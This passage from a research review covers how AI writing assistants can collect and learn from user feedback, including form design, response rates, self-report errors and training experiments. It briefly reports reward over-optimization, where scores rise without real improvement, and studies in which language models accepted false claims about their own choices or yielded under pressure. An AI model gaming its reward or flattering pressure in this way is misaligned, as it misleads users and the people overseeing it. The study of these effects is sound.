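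The wording above the text box changed what people thought it was for. When it read "Do you have any other feedback?", some people thought they could only raise problems missing from the menu. Frik and colleagues therefore suggest inviting "additional comments", so that users can also explain a cause they have already ticked. A few people thought a box only two or three lines high meant the company wanted a short answer.

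Every menu in the inspected products covered the quality of the output, but only some covered harm, bias or offensive content, and several of those put it on a second level or in a separate reporting process. Without such an option, users may not realise that the company wants to hear about these problems. Too many fine distinctions didn't help either, since participants who chose "Stereotyping or bias" or "Harmful or unsafe" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate". The researchers recommend merging the three options into two, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful", and keeping them even if people seldom use them.

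Products asked for reasons less often, or in less detail, after positive ratings than after negative ones. The prototype likewise offered a text box but no menu after a thumbs-up, and about half of the participants thought a menu would help. If a writer accepts a rewrite without giving a reason, the developer doesn't know whether training should preserve its wording, its timing or both.

The final guidelines give thumbs-up and thumbs-down separate menus of six to eight options each. The positive menu covers qualities such as ease of use, time saved and usefulness. Only the thumb is required. Users can also choose several options, add free text and, where feasible, withdraw their feedback within a few seconds. A separate "Report a problem" link is for people who don't think a thumb is serious enough. The company thanks users without promising a personal reply.

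Frik and colleagues instructed every participant to report a problem, so their study shows which forms people understand but not which they would fill in unasked. When asked about screenshots, for example, most participants thought attaching one could be useful, but many then said they probably wouldn't bother.

### How many people answer

Measured response rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of conversations. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rates to developers' reluctance to interrupt their work.

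Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 received far more feedback in 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31% of BlenderBot's users rated at least one message. Ratings appeared in 19% of conversations but covered only about 4% of the bot's messages, which was still several times the rate at Google. A likely explanation is that BlenderBot's users had come to a public website to try out a research chatbot, while Google's developers were trying to finish code. The Google figure is probably the better guide for a writing assistant.

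After giving a message a thumbs-down, BlenderBot's users could pick one of four reasons. They labelled 48% of the disliked messages nonsensical, 39% off topic and 4% inappropriate, and chose "other" for the remaining 9%.

People seem to give less feedback when it takes more effort. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 76% said they had used the thumbs, but only 29% had ever written a comment in the feedback window. Among those who used the thumbs, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. Among those who wrote comments, 26% said the same. The researchers sought out people who had given feedback and relied on their memories, so these figures are not response rates. The difference between thumbs and text is still informative because it comes from the same people.

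Frik and colleagues warn that users who think they must give details may close the form without submitting even a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers can avoid losing these ratings by making the explanation an optional second step, so that those users still leave a rating and others add a reason.

Even so, reasons accumulate slowly. If an assistant makes 10,000 suggestions, writers rate 0.6% of them, and a third of the ratings come with a reason, that leaves 20 reasons. If eight of those are "bad moment", the share is 40%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 20% to 60%, even if those 20 writers were a random sample.

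### Who answers

People who give feedback almost certainly aren't a random sample of users. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily users of ChatGPT were more likely than others to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak. Of the 78 respondents who hadn't given feedback, 35% said they didn't know they could, which was the most common explanation. A better-placed feedback button might reach these people, but not those who know about it and don't care to use it. Very good and very bad responses may also be over-represented, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) cautions about ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude.

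Selection can distort the reasons as well as the ratings. Suppose 1,000 writers dislike the timing of a rewrite and another 1,000 dislike its wording. The first group are in mid-sentence, so only 1% of them explain their complaint. The second group have stopped to read the rewrite, and 3% of them explain theirs. The developer receives 10 complaints about timing and 30 about wording, and concludes that wording is the bigger problem by three to one. Collecting more feedback through the same form would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong ratio. To correct it, the developer could question a small random sample of writers, including those who never click anything, and try to get answers from most of them.

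### When to ask

Asking users for reasons right away interrupts their work, but the output is still in front of them. If the question waits until the next day, the writer may not remember the rewrite, let alone what was wrong with it. Waiting for a pause in the same session is a compromise. None of these user studies compared the three timings, so there is only indirect evidence for choosing among them.

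One study supports interviewing people soon after the task. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model interviewed people about a chatbot as soon as they had finished talking to it, and also asked them for a rating. Many gave a perfect 5. Scores generated automatically from the interview answers were more spread out, with a considerable number of 1s and 2s. The researchers conclude that interviews are better at finding out what people really think, but the automatic scoring may simply have been harsher than the people were. Either way, the answers contained complaints that the ratings did not show.

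An interview takes too long to run after every dismissed suggestion. It may suit the random sample, whose members could agree to it in advance and answer after they finish writing.

Another drawback of asking at once is that people may respond in anger. Several participants in the eBay study thought it would be useful to withdraw feedback, for instance if they had sent it in the heat of the moment. Most of them were content with a window of six seconds, although that seems too short to calm down.

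### When people misstate their reasons

People can be sincere about their reasons and still be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that we have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind our judgements, so when asked why we chose something, we rely on a theory of what would plausibly make a person choose it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with four identical pairs of stockings. Participants preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences that didn't exist. The interrupted writer could similarly blame the wording of a rewrite for an irritation that the interruption caused, because wording is the obvious thing to judge.

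Wu tested how easily this happens with AI responses. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed 9% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, for its "specific and accurate information". Explanations written after unnoticed swaps were as long as genuine ones and took as much time to write, so a developer couldn't use length or writing time to filter them out.

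The experiment shows that people can explain choices they never made, but not that their explanations of real choices are usually false. The participants were also judging unfamiliar text that had no bearing on their lives, and they couldn't see the two answers side by side when they wrote. A writer is much less likely to be wrong about whether a box appeared in the middle of a sentence.

Early critics of Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion objected that the pair had never defined which processes people can't report on, and that some of the supporting experiments used unsuitable statistics. More recent evidence is more favourable to self-reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) report five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several respects, such as homes or films, and then described how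 they had decided. The researchers used computational models to infer the decision process from the choices. Accuracy varied considerably between people, but many participants described their process very accurately, and they did better than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

Both findings can be true. People may know which qualities they weighed but miss an influence they would never count as a reason, such as the position of a pair of stockings. If so, a writer's stated reason is more trustworthy when the real cause is something writers see as a legitimate complaint. Listing "bad moment" in the menu could help just by leading writers to see it as a legitimate complaint.

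Other people can check some reasons but not all. Xu, Ju and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge samples of BlenderBot's messages. A majority rated 83% of the messages without feedback as good, compared with 38% of those that users had called off topic, 53% of those they had called nonsensical and 71% of those they had disliked for "other" reasons. Some of the users who chose "other" were surely careless or mischievous. But a crowdworker who sees only the text would also reject a valid complaint about something outside it, such as the interrupted writer's.

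A developer can sometimes check a reason by comparing it with the log. If a writer picks "bad moment" and the log shows typing a second before the box appeared, the two agree. If the writer hadn't touched the keyboard for a minute, the reason is doubtful, or the writer meant something other than being interrupted mid-sentence. The strongest check is to test the reason on later suggestions, as the TRACE algorithm does.

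Wu proposes letting people say how confident they are, checking their answers for consistency and having them state their criteria before they choose. Confidence matters because errors do the most harm in close comparisons. Wu trained two small reward models on data with 30% of the preference labels reversed. The models learned almost nothing useful when the reversed pairs had the narrowest margins, but they still learned most of the signal when the reversed pairs were the clearest ones. A "not sure" option would keep some guesses out of the data.

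Letting a language model supply the reasons instead creates other problems. Wu told 15 models, in a neutral tone, that they had preferred the response they had in fact rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected the mistake, but the others accepted it in 4 to 33% of cases. When Wu named the right response but pressured the models to change their minds, the median rate of giving in was 91% across 13 models. People may similarly accept a reason that an assistant suggests. A writer asked "Was it the timing?" may say yes just to get back to work.

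### A form for the interrupted writer

These findings suggest a feedback form for the writer whose sentence the assistant interrupted, although nobody has tested it as a whole. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons would appear directly below the proposed rewrite, where all of the eBay participants noticed them. A bold label above the buttons, "Share feedback on this suggestion", would let the writer know that the vote is about this rewrite and not the whole assistant.

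When the writer clicks thumbs-down, the box closes and the assistant records the rating. Nothing else appears while the writer is typing, because the low response rate among the Google developers suggests that people at work won't stop to explain. In the eBay prototype, by contrast, the form opened at once.

At the next pause, a small panel appears in the margin. It shows the original sentence, the rewrite and the words the writer was typing when the box opened. Wu's participants explained the wrong answer when they could no longer see both, so the writer should have the whole situation in view. The panel is headed "Would you like to tell us more? Choose all that apply", since many eBay participants didn't realise that they could choose several causes. It offers eight:

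- Changed my meaning
- Bad moment
- Covered my text
- Don't want help with wording
- Already noticed the problem
- Offensive or harmful
- Technical problem
- Other

The first five options are the complaints that a developer can't tell apart when all they have is a thumbs-down. The form merges the two options for harm that Frik and colleagues recommend to keep the list at eight, so the assistant's main menu keeps a separate "Report a problem" link. The first five options appear in random order for each writer. Frik and colleagues would put the most common causes first, which is quicker to use, but the stockings experiment gives developers a reason to check whether writers are just picking whatever is at the top.

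A "Not sure" button and a four-line box for additional comments appear below the list. The writer can also highlight words in the rewrite and comment on them, as in FeedbackGPT. All of this is optional. If the writer ignores the panel and resumes typing, it closes and doesn't come back for that suggestion.

If the writer picks "Bad moment", the panel shows what the assistant will do next: "Suggestions in this document will wait until you pause." Two buttons beside this message, "Undo" and "Use in all documents", let the writer correct a wrong inference and choose where the reason applies. Frik and colleagues found that companies seldom tell users how they will benefit from giving feedback, whereas this message describes an immediate benefit.

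A thumbs-up opens a panel of the same design, with its own reasons, such as "Better wording", "Good moment" and "Caught something I'd missed". The developer also invites a small random sample of writers to a short interview at the end of a session, whether or not they have clicked anything. If complaints about timing are much more common in the interviews than in the panels, the writers who were interrupted haven't been answering the panels.

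## Training experiments with reasons collected on request

Once a developer has such a form, they can directly test whether the answers make a better assistant by training one system on them and another on bare verdicts, then comparing the two. The training data for each system should take annotators the same amount of time to produce, because a developer with a fixed budget can spend it on reasons or on more ratings. Most experiments instead use the same number of examples for each system, which ignores the extra time it takes to give reasons.

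### Asking which feature mattered

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018), an early test from robotics, taught a simulated car how its user wanted it to drive. The car's reward was a weighted sum of seven features, such as its speed and its distance from other cars, and the program had to find the weights. Users watched two short drives and said which they preferred. In the richer version, they also answered a *feature question* by picking the feature most responsible for their preference.

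The program assumes that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward between drives A and B:

P(f) ∝ exp(β × θ_f × |Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B)|)

Here θ_f is the weight of feature f, Φ_f is the feature's total over the drive, and a higher β means people pick the right feature more reliably. Suppose drive A is one unit faster than B and stays one unit further from other cars, and the user prefers A. One hypothesis gives speed a weight of 0.9 and distance 0.1, and another gives them the reverse. Both predict this choice equally well, so the comparison leaves each with a probability of 50%. If the user then names speed, and β is 2.5, as in the simulations of imperfect users, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 88%.

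Ten students answered 20 questions of each type. In ten new traffic situations, they then chose between a drive based on the comparisons alone and one based on the richer answers, and they preferred the second 74% of the time. However, the richer questions took more time because each needs two answers. If naming a feature took as long as comparing two drives, the comparison-only method should have had 40 comparisons instead of 20 to equalize the time.

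Feature questions may also have made the comparisons more reliable. In a pilot study, people's choices matched their estimated preferences much more consistently when a feature question came with each comparison. But the program had chosen pairs of drives that differed in only a few features, and such pairs are probably easier to compare.

The simulations also support a "Not sure" button. For one set of true weights, letting users skip difficult feature questions raised the probability the program assigned to nearly correct weights from 0.6 to about 0.8. When the program was also designed to predict and avoid the questions users would skip, the probability fell to 0.23. Basu and colleagues had expected the better model of users to help, but suspect it interfered with how the program chose its questions.

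Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) later asked people which features of an example they liked, and tested this approach on simple choices involving images and text. In both studies people had to name the features, which is harder when the complaint is about rhythm than when it is about timing.

### Finding the features in free comments

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let people comment in their own words. They built a game in which a learner has eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. A teacher who can see the values then types a message. When 104 pairs played, teachers praised or criticised what the learner had done in 63% of rounds, as in "Not a good move", and described the shapes in 34%, as in "I think Yellow is bad". Only 6% of rounds contained an instruction about where the learner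 should have gone.

To learn from these messages, a program turns each one into a sentiment score, ζ, and a list of the features it concerns, **f**. Praise and criticism concern every feature of what the learner just collected, while a description concerns only the features it names. The program then fits a linear regression,

ζ = **f** · **w** + noise

where **w** contains the teacher's liking for each feature.

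The same regression could serve the writing assistant. Suppose it tracks two features of a suggestion, whether the rewrite is short and whether it arrives mid-sentence. A short rewrite arrives mid-sentence, and the writer types "Not great", which scores −2. The comment concerns both features equally, so

½ w_short + ½ w_mid = −2

Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. Sumers and colleagues start from the assumption that all weights are probably near zero, and with their settings the regression estimates both at −1.9. So far it has learned no more than from a thumbs-down. The writer then adds, "I do like the short ones", which scores +6 and concerns only brevity:

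w_short = 6

Together the two equations give w_short = 6 and w_mid = −10. The regression estimates 5.7 and −9.0 because it allows for some noise and still shrinks the weights towards zero. The second comment didn't mention timing, but it showed that brevity couldn't explain the first complaint.

In a live test, 148 new teachers each taught one of three programs. Averaged over ten rounds, the plain regression collected 34.7% of the available points, a neural network trained on the earlier games collected 35.0%, and a version of the regression with two extra assumptions collected 42.8%. That was close to the 44.3% collected by human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score. The first assumption was that a bare mention, such as "pink circles", is a recommendation. The second was that features the teacher doesn't mention matter less. The second assumption would be risky for the writing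 assistant, because a writer who complains about timing may care just as much about wording.

Sumers and colleagues also trained the programs on one type of message at a time, drawn from the recorded games. The best program scored 58.2% after learning from descriptions and 50.4% after learning from praise and criticism, which roughly compares reasons with bare verdicts. The comparison used the same number of recorded exchanges for each type but did not control for the effort teachers put into them, since they had unlimited time to write.

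### Naming the part that failed

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) compared several types of feedback on real conversations with two chatbots that search the internet before replying, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. Crowdworkers proposed 1,108 tasks, such as finding small dog breeds that suit people with allergies, and others worked through them with the bots. The dataset, FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search), contains over 14,000 dialogues with feedback on every bot reply.

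After each reply, the worker said whether it was satisfactory and, if not, wrote what was wrong with it. The worker then chose from a menu: the bot should have searched for something else, it should have made better use of the search results, there was some other problem, or the reply was fine. Workers who reported a problem also supplied a better search query, the relevant passage from the results, or a better reply. The bot used this correction in its next turn so that one mistake wouldn't spoil the rest of the conversation.

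The researchers used each type of feedback in the way that seemed to suit it:

- **Corrections:** They trained the bot to imitate the better replies. In a separate version, they trained its components on the better queries and passages.
- **Free text:** They trained the bot to predict the worker's comment, with a marker to distinguish comments from ordinary replies.
- **Verdicts:** They trained a separate model to predict whether a reply would satisfy the worker. In *reranking*, this model picks the best of several candidate replies. In *reward-based learning*, the bot also trains on the replies it picks.
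- **Verdicts with DIRECTOR:** In this method, the bot has two outputs for every possible next word. One estimates how likely the word is, and the other how likely it is to belong to a good reply. The bot combines both when it chooses the word.

The percentages of good replies in the table come from new conversations with crowdworkers. The F1 scores measure how much a reply's words overlap with those of a reference answer, on tasks not in the training data.

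| Feedback | Method | BlenderBot 2, good replies | SeeKeR, good replies | BlenderBot 2, F1 | SeeKeR, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.2% | 49.3% | 15.3 | 20.8 |
| Free text | Predicting the comment | 37.0% | 51.3% | 16.8 | 19.7 |
| Verdicts | Reward-based learning | 36.4% | – | 14.3 | – |
| Verdicts | Reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% | 16.3 | 20.9 |
| Verdicts | DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% | 17.6 | 20.7 |
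| Better replies | Imitation | 40.3% | 52.2% | 17.0 | 19.5 |
| Better replies and verdicts | Imitation and reranking | – | – | 18.0 | 19.8 |
| Component corrections | Imitation | 42.0% | 56.7% | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Component corrections and verdicts | DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% | 16.0 | 20.9 |

Component corrections beat every other single type of feedback in the conversations, probably because they give the faulty part a direct target. If the bot searched for the wrong thing, a thumbs-down on the reply doesn't show whether the search or the writing was at fault, but a better query gives an example of what the search component should have produced. Consistent with this, workers blamed the search query in 12.1% of BlenderBot 2's replies before training and 8.4% after component corrections, while the figure stayed above 11% with every method that didn't use these corrections.

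The bot's design also mattered. SeeKeR picks out the relevant knowledge in one step and writes its reply in another, so the researchers could train each step on its own corrections. BlenderBot 2 has no separate step for picking out knowledge, and after training on component corrections, it misused search results in 20.8% of replies, up slightly from 18.6%.

Free text did worse, perhaps because the researchers trained the bot to predict the comments. Learning to predict "you ignored my budget" teaches a bot something about budgets, but it doesn't train the bot to write a different reply. Xu and colleagues thought other methods might get more from the comments.

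Verdicts and component corrections worked best together because they trained different parts of the system. The corrections taught each component what to produce, and the verdicts taught DIRECTOR's second output which replies to avoid. A model trained only by imitation can't learn from a bad reply unless someone supplies a better one.

The advantage of component corrections is less clear for two reasons. First, the researchers didn't test the menu choice by itself. The winning method used the queries and passages that workers supplied after making their choice, so the experiment doesn't show how much "bad search" would have helped without a better search. The first round of training data also contained more of these corrections (5,179 queries and 6,875 passages) than rewritten replies (6,601). Second, the advantage nearly disappeared on new tasks when the researchers measured word overlap.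 With the combined method, SeeKeR's F1 score rose only from 20.8 to 20.9, and BlenderBot 2 did better with verdicts alone.

The comparison did not control for annotator time. The workers gave every type of feedback on the same replies, but finding the right passage in a set of search results takes much longer than clicking "unsatisfactory". The researchers could have used that time to collect many more verdicts. They also warn that asking for so much detail might drive away real users, and think free text or light feedback may suit a public product better.

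The corrections remained useful for a larger model, which matters if they are expensive to collect. BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion parameters, was trained on other conversations and on corrections that workers had given to models with about 3 billion parameters. It gave good replies 64.8% of the time, compared with 43.0% for a general language model of the same size that was shown only a few examples.

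### A reward for each sentence and each kind of error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that came closest to equal annotator time for the two kinds of feedback. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, they trained a model to answer questions from several passages of text. Crowdworkers marked three kinds of error in its answers: phrases that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent; sentences that were false or that the passages didn't support; and missing information. The same workers also compared four answers to each question in pairs. Each kind of feedback took about six minutes per question, because reading four long answers closely takes as long as marking the errors in one.

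The researchers trained one reward model for each kind of error. Ordinary RLHF gives a single reward at the end of an answer, but here each reward arrives at the end of the segment it concerns. The reward for the token at position t, where a token is a word or part of one, is

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1(t = T_j^k) × w_k × R_k(x, y, j) − β log [ P_θ(a_t | s_t) / P_init(a_t | s_t) ]

In the first term, x is the question, y is the answer, k is the kind of error and j is the segment. R_k is the reward model's score for that segment, and w_k is the weight the developer gives to errors of kind k. The factor 1(t = T_j^k) equals 1 if segment j ends at position t and 0 otherwise. The second term is a penalty that keeps the model close to the initial model by comparing how likely each is to produce token a_t after the preceding text s_t.

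Suppose an answer has two relevant sentences, and the second is false. The relevance and factuality models each give +1 to a good segment and −1 to a bad one, and Wu and colleagues weight relevance at 0.3 and factuality at 0.5. Leaving the penalty aside, the first sentence earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and the second earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The answer also gets a completeness score at the end. With a single reward for the whole answer, the true and false sentences would get the same score.

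A separate experiment tested the effect of this placement alone. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write less toxic text, giving it either one reward per text or a reward after each sentence. They sampled four continuations of each prompt and recorded the toxicity of the worst, which averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with one reward per text and 0.081 with a reward after each sentence. Both versions used the same automatic toxicity detector and no annotators, so the difference between them came from showing the model where the toxic sentence was.

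People who judged the question-answering model's answers preferred the overall quality of those from fine-grained training in 30.5% of cases and those from ordinary preference training in 24.5%, and saw no difference in the rest. The advantage was larger for completeness, at 19.5% to 9.5%. Fine-grained training also produced fewer false statements and fewer irrelevant or repetitive phrases. Ordinary preference training had made such phrases more common.

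So training with reasons worked better at roughly equal cost, though by only six percentage points on overall quality. The annotators were paid to read closely, as in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, and here the researchers also controlled the quality of their marks.

People's marks also don't show how much each fault matters. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the developers decided this by choosing the weight of each reward. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the answers by about a third and, by the reward model's estimate, lowered the share of factually sound sentences from 86% to 76%. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages, which made its answers complete but hard to use. In the case of the interrupted writer, developers would similarly have to decide how many good rewrites to give up to avoid one interruption.

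### When finer feedback did worse

One alternative is to learn the weights from people's overall judgements. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, tried this for images generated from text descriptions. They had about 5,000 images, each rated from 1 to 4 by nine people. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. The other first predicted up to twelve finer qualities, such as distortion, photorealism and whether the image contained the right objects, and then combined them into a rating.

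The direct model predicted people's ratings better, even though both models had the same number of images. But when the researchers used each reward model to choose among newly generated images, people showed no clear preference. They favoured the direct model's choices 25.6% of the time and the finer model's 24.9%, and were unsure the rest of the time.

To find out why, Collins and colleagues replaced people's ratings with an artificial rule that classified an image as good or bad by checking whether it was photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic. A model that learned these three qualities now beat the direct one. Adding further qualities helped little, and a model that learned only qualities outside the rule did far worse. Finer feedback therefore worked better when the researchers knew which qualities determined the verdict.

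In the first experiment, they didn't know. In both experiments, another language model also supplied the finer scores, which may not have matched what people would have said. The finer model could only use a weighted sum of the qualities, which might be too simple for people's taste in images. By contrast, Wu and colleagues had people mark the errors, chose kinds of error they wanted to eliminate, and measured those same errors afterwards.

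A menu of reasons carries the same risk. If writers reject suggestions mainly because the box showing them covers their text, and the menu lists only faults in the wording, a reward model that has to predict each rejection from the listed reasons alone will do worse than one that predicts the thumbs directly. An "Other" option with a text box can reveal missing reasons, but somebody has to read the answers and update the menu.

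When Collins and colleagues compared the models' efficiency, they assumed that every quality takes equally long to judge. On that assumption, the direct model was much more efficient. They then timed people's judgements in their comparison of new images. An overall preference took 52.7 seconds on average, while the eight judgements of image quality took between 12.8 and 56.1 seconds each. Those eight add up to about 186 seconds, three and a half times as long as the overall judgement.

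### Written critiques for a model that keeps changing

Reward models also go out of date. As the assistant learns to score well, its outputs become unlike the ones people gave feedback on, and eventually its score rises without the outputs improving, which is called *over-optimization*. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether fresh written critiques can prevent this. They trained the assistant against a reward model for a while, collected critiques of its latest outputs, updated the reward model and resumed training.

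A stronger language model stood in for the human expert. In one test, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 critiqued the stories and scored them out of 100. In the other test, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. After learning from the expert's critiques, each student model also served as its own grader.

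Ye and Benton first trained each student directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings. This raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured how much of that gain the students could achieve with fewer expert gradings.

| How the grader learned | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No critiques, only the expert's instructions | 8% of the gain | 39% |
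| Guidance from critiques placed in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer gradings | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Putting guidance in the prompt helped Qwen3-8B, but Haiku 4.5 did no better with it than with the expert's instructions alone. Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable model may gain less from explicit instructions on how to grade. Even for Qwen3-8B, revising the guidance after the first round added little. Changing the grader's weights worked for both models.

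The closest test of critiques against ratings used a grader trained on the expert's scores without the text. It had the same number of gradings as the largest critique-trained version, but was over-optimized within 200 training steps in every round. Graders trained on critiques alone did as well as those trained on both critiques and scores. But the score-only grader produced a number immediately, while the others wrote out an assessment first, so some of their advantage could have come from that extra reasoning. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

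The experiments measured the number of gradings, not the time they took, and a language model writes a critique in moments. A human expert would have to read the story either way, but would surely need longer to write a detailed critique than to choose a score. If reading and critiquing a story took five times as long as reading and scoring it, needing 20 times fewer gradings would cut the expert's time to a quarter, but needing three times fewer would increase it by two thirds.

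### Comparisons with a written reason

A shorter kind of text is a reason attached to an ordinary comparison. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) shows why reasons are needed, using the example of a robot that must pick up a box large enough for toys. In every training example, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward model can predict all the choices by colour, and then send the robot to the small box when the colours are swapped. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, but the reason "because it picks up the large box" would, because it identifies size as the basis for the choice.

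Their method, ReCouPLe, represents each recorded movement of the robot as a vector, φ. A language model turns the task description and the reason into vectors θ and ψ. The reward is the product φ · θ, and ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

φ_along = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_along

In a simple example, vectors have two coordinates, one for size and one for redness. Picking up the large red box is (3, 2), picking up the small blue box is (1, 0), and the task vector is (1, 1). The rewards are 5 and 1, and redness accounts for half of the difference. The reason "because it is large" has the vector (1, 0). The parts of the rewards along this vector are 3 and 1, and the remainders are 2 and 0.

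One part of the training penalty now requires the model to predict the choice from 3 and 1 alone. A second part has two versions. The stricter version is the squared difference between the remainders, here (2 − 0)² = 4, which pushes the model to ignore colour. The looser version only requires the reason to account for more of the difference than the remainder does. It suits cases in which people have many different reasons, since a person who mentions size may care about other things too. A third part stops the model from putting the whole reward into the stated reason.

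In simulated robot tasks, ReCouPLe predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as the alternatives when misleading cues changed. Robots trained with it on a new task performed up to twice as well, because a reason such as "avoids collisions" can apply to many tasks. All the methods learned from the same comparisons, so the test doesn't account for the extra effort of collecting reasons. It also used deliberately confounded cues, the case where reasons should help most. In a product whose suggestions vary more, further ratings could separate some of the causes, as they did for the short rewrite that arrived at a pause.

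Writing a reason for every comparison takes people a long time, so several researchers have models do it. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) added machine-written reasons to existing preference datasets and reported that these improved learning. *RationalRewards* (2026) applies the idea to images. The researchers showed a large model which of two images people preferred and had it explain why. They kept only the explanations that were enough to predict the preference, which was about 72% of them. They then trained a smaller reward model on these explanations, using a tenth to a twentieth of the usual preference data. They attribute the lower data requirement to what the large model had already learned.

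Having a model write the explanations takes no annotator time beyond the original choices, but the explanations aren't evidence of people's reasons. A model given the verdict can write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the person's own reason, and the filter only checks that the explanation fits the verdict. In the stockings experiment described by Nisbett and Wilson, "better fabric" would have passed the filter. A model given only the text would also miss the interrupted writer's complaint.

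Reasons from people carry some information about what to change in a response. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analyzes HelpSteer3, where annotators explained their choices in writing. It converts the responses and comments into vectors, then measures how closely the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one matches the direction from the rejected response's comment to the preferred response's comment. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average similarity is 0.07, compared with 0.00 when the comments are shuffled. It is highest for programming, at 0.10, and lowest for multilingual tasks, at 0.03. Some of this similarity may come from comments that repeat words from the responses, and the analysis doesn't train an assistant on the comments.

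## Training on what users say in later messages

The annotators in these experiments gave reasons because researchers asked for them. Users of chat assistants often give reasons in their follow-up messages without being asked. A user who types "shorter, and drop the bullet points" only wants a better answer, but has also pointed out two faults in the last one. To train on such messages, a developer has to find them among ordinary requests, turn each one into a training signal and decide how widely it should apply.

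### What users say next

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted this feedback into five kinds. They used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations with more than one exchange and excluded any that were offensive or not in English. Feedback appeared 101 times, in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations. The examples in the table are what a writer might say about a draft grant application.

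| Kind of follow-up | Example | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "I meant a summary for people outside the field" | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Which of the two deadlines is that?" | 24 |
| Correction | "No, the grant runs for two years" | 18 |
| Complaint without a correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Praise | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

A developer learns little more from praise, or from a complaint without a correction, than from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These make up only 22 of the 101 instances. The other 79 give the developer some information about what the response should have been, although a rephrased request does so only when compared with the original. Praise may be rare because it doesn't benefit the user, whereas a correction can lead to a better answer.

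Estimates of how often users give feedback in later messages differ widely. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 randomly chosen conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for sharing their logs. They found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, used GPT-4 to label messages from the same collection and found feedback in at most 12.8% of the 148,715 conversations with more than one exchange. Most WildChat conversations end after one exchange, so this is about 2% of the whole collection.

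GPT-4 found only 48% of the dissatisfied messages in a sample that people had also labelled, and 83% of the messages it flagged were real complaints. Correcting for both errors would raise the share of dissatisfied messages from 4.4% to about 7.6%, still far below the share Liu and colleagues found. Most of the gap probably comes from what each group counted as feedback. Liu and colleagues included any request for information that the response should have contained, which could cover most messages in a long conversation about one document. Even the uncorrected 4.4% is several times the share of turns that Google's developers rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

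Praise is risky to train on. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were worse written and slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Many came from users trying to make the model break its safety rules, who praised it when it complied. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were the best written, but they were again slightly more toxic. Complaints were rarely a reaction to refusals, which made up less than 3% of responses in both collections and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

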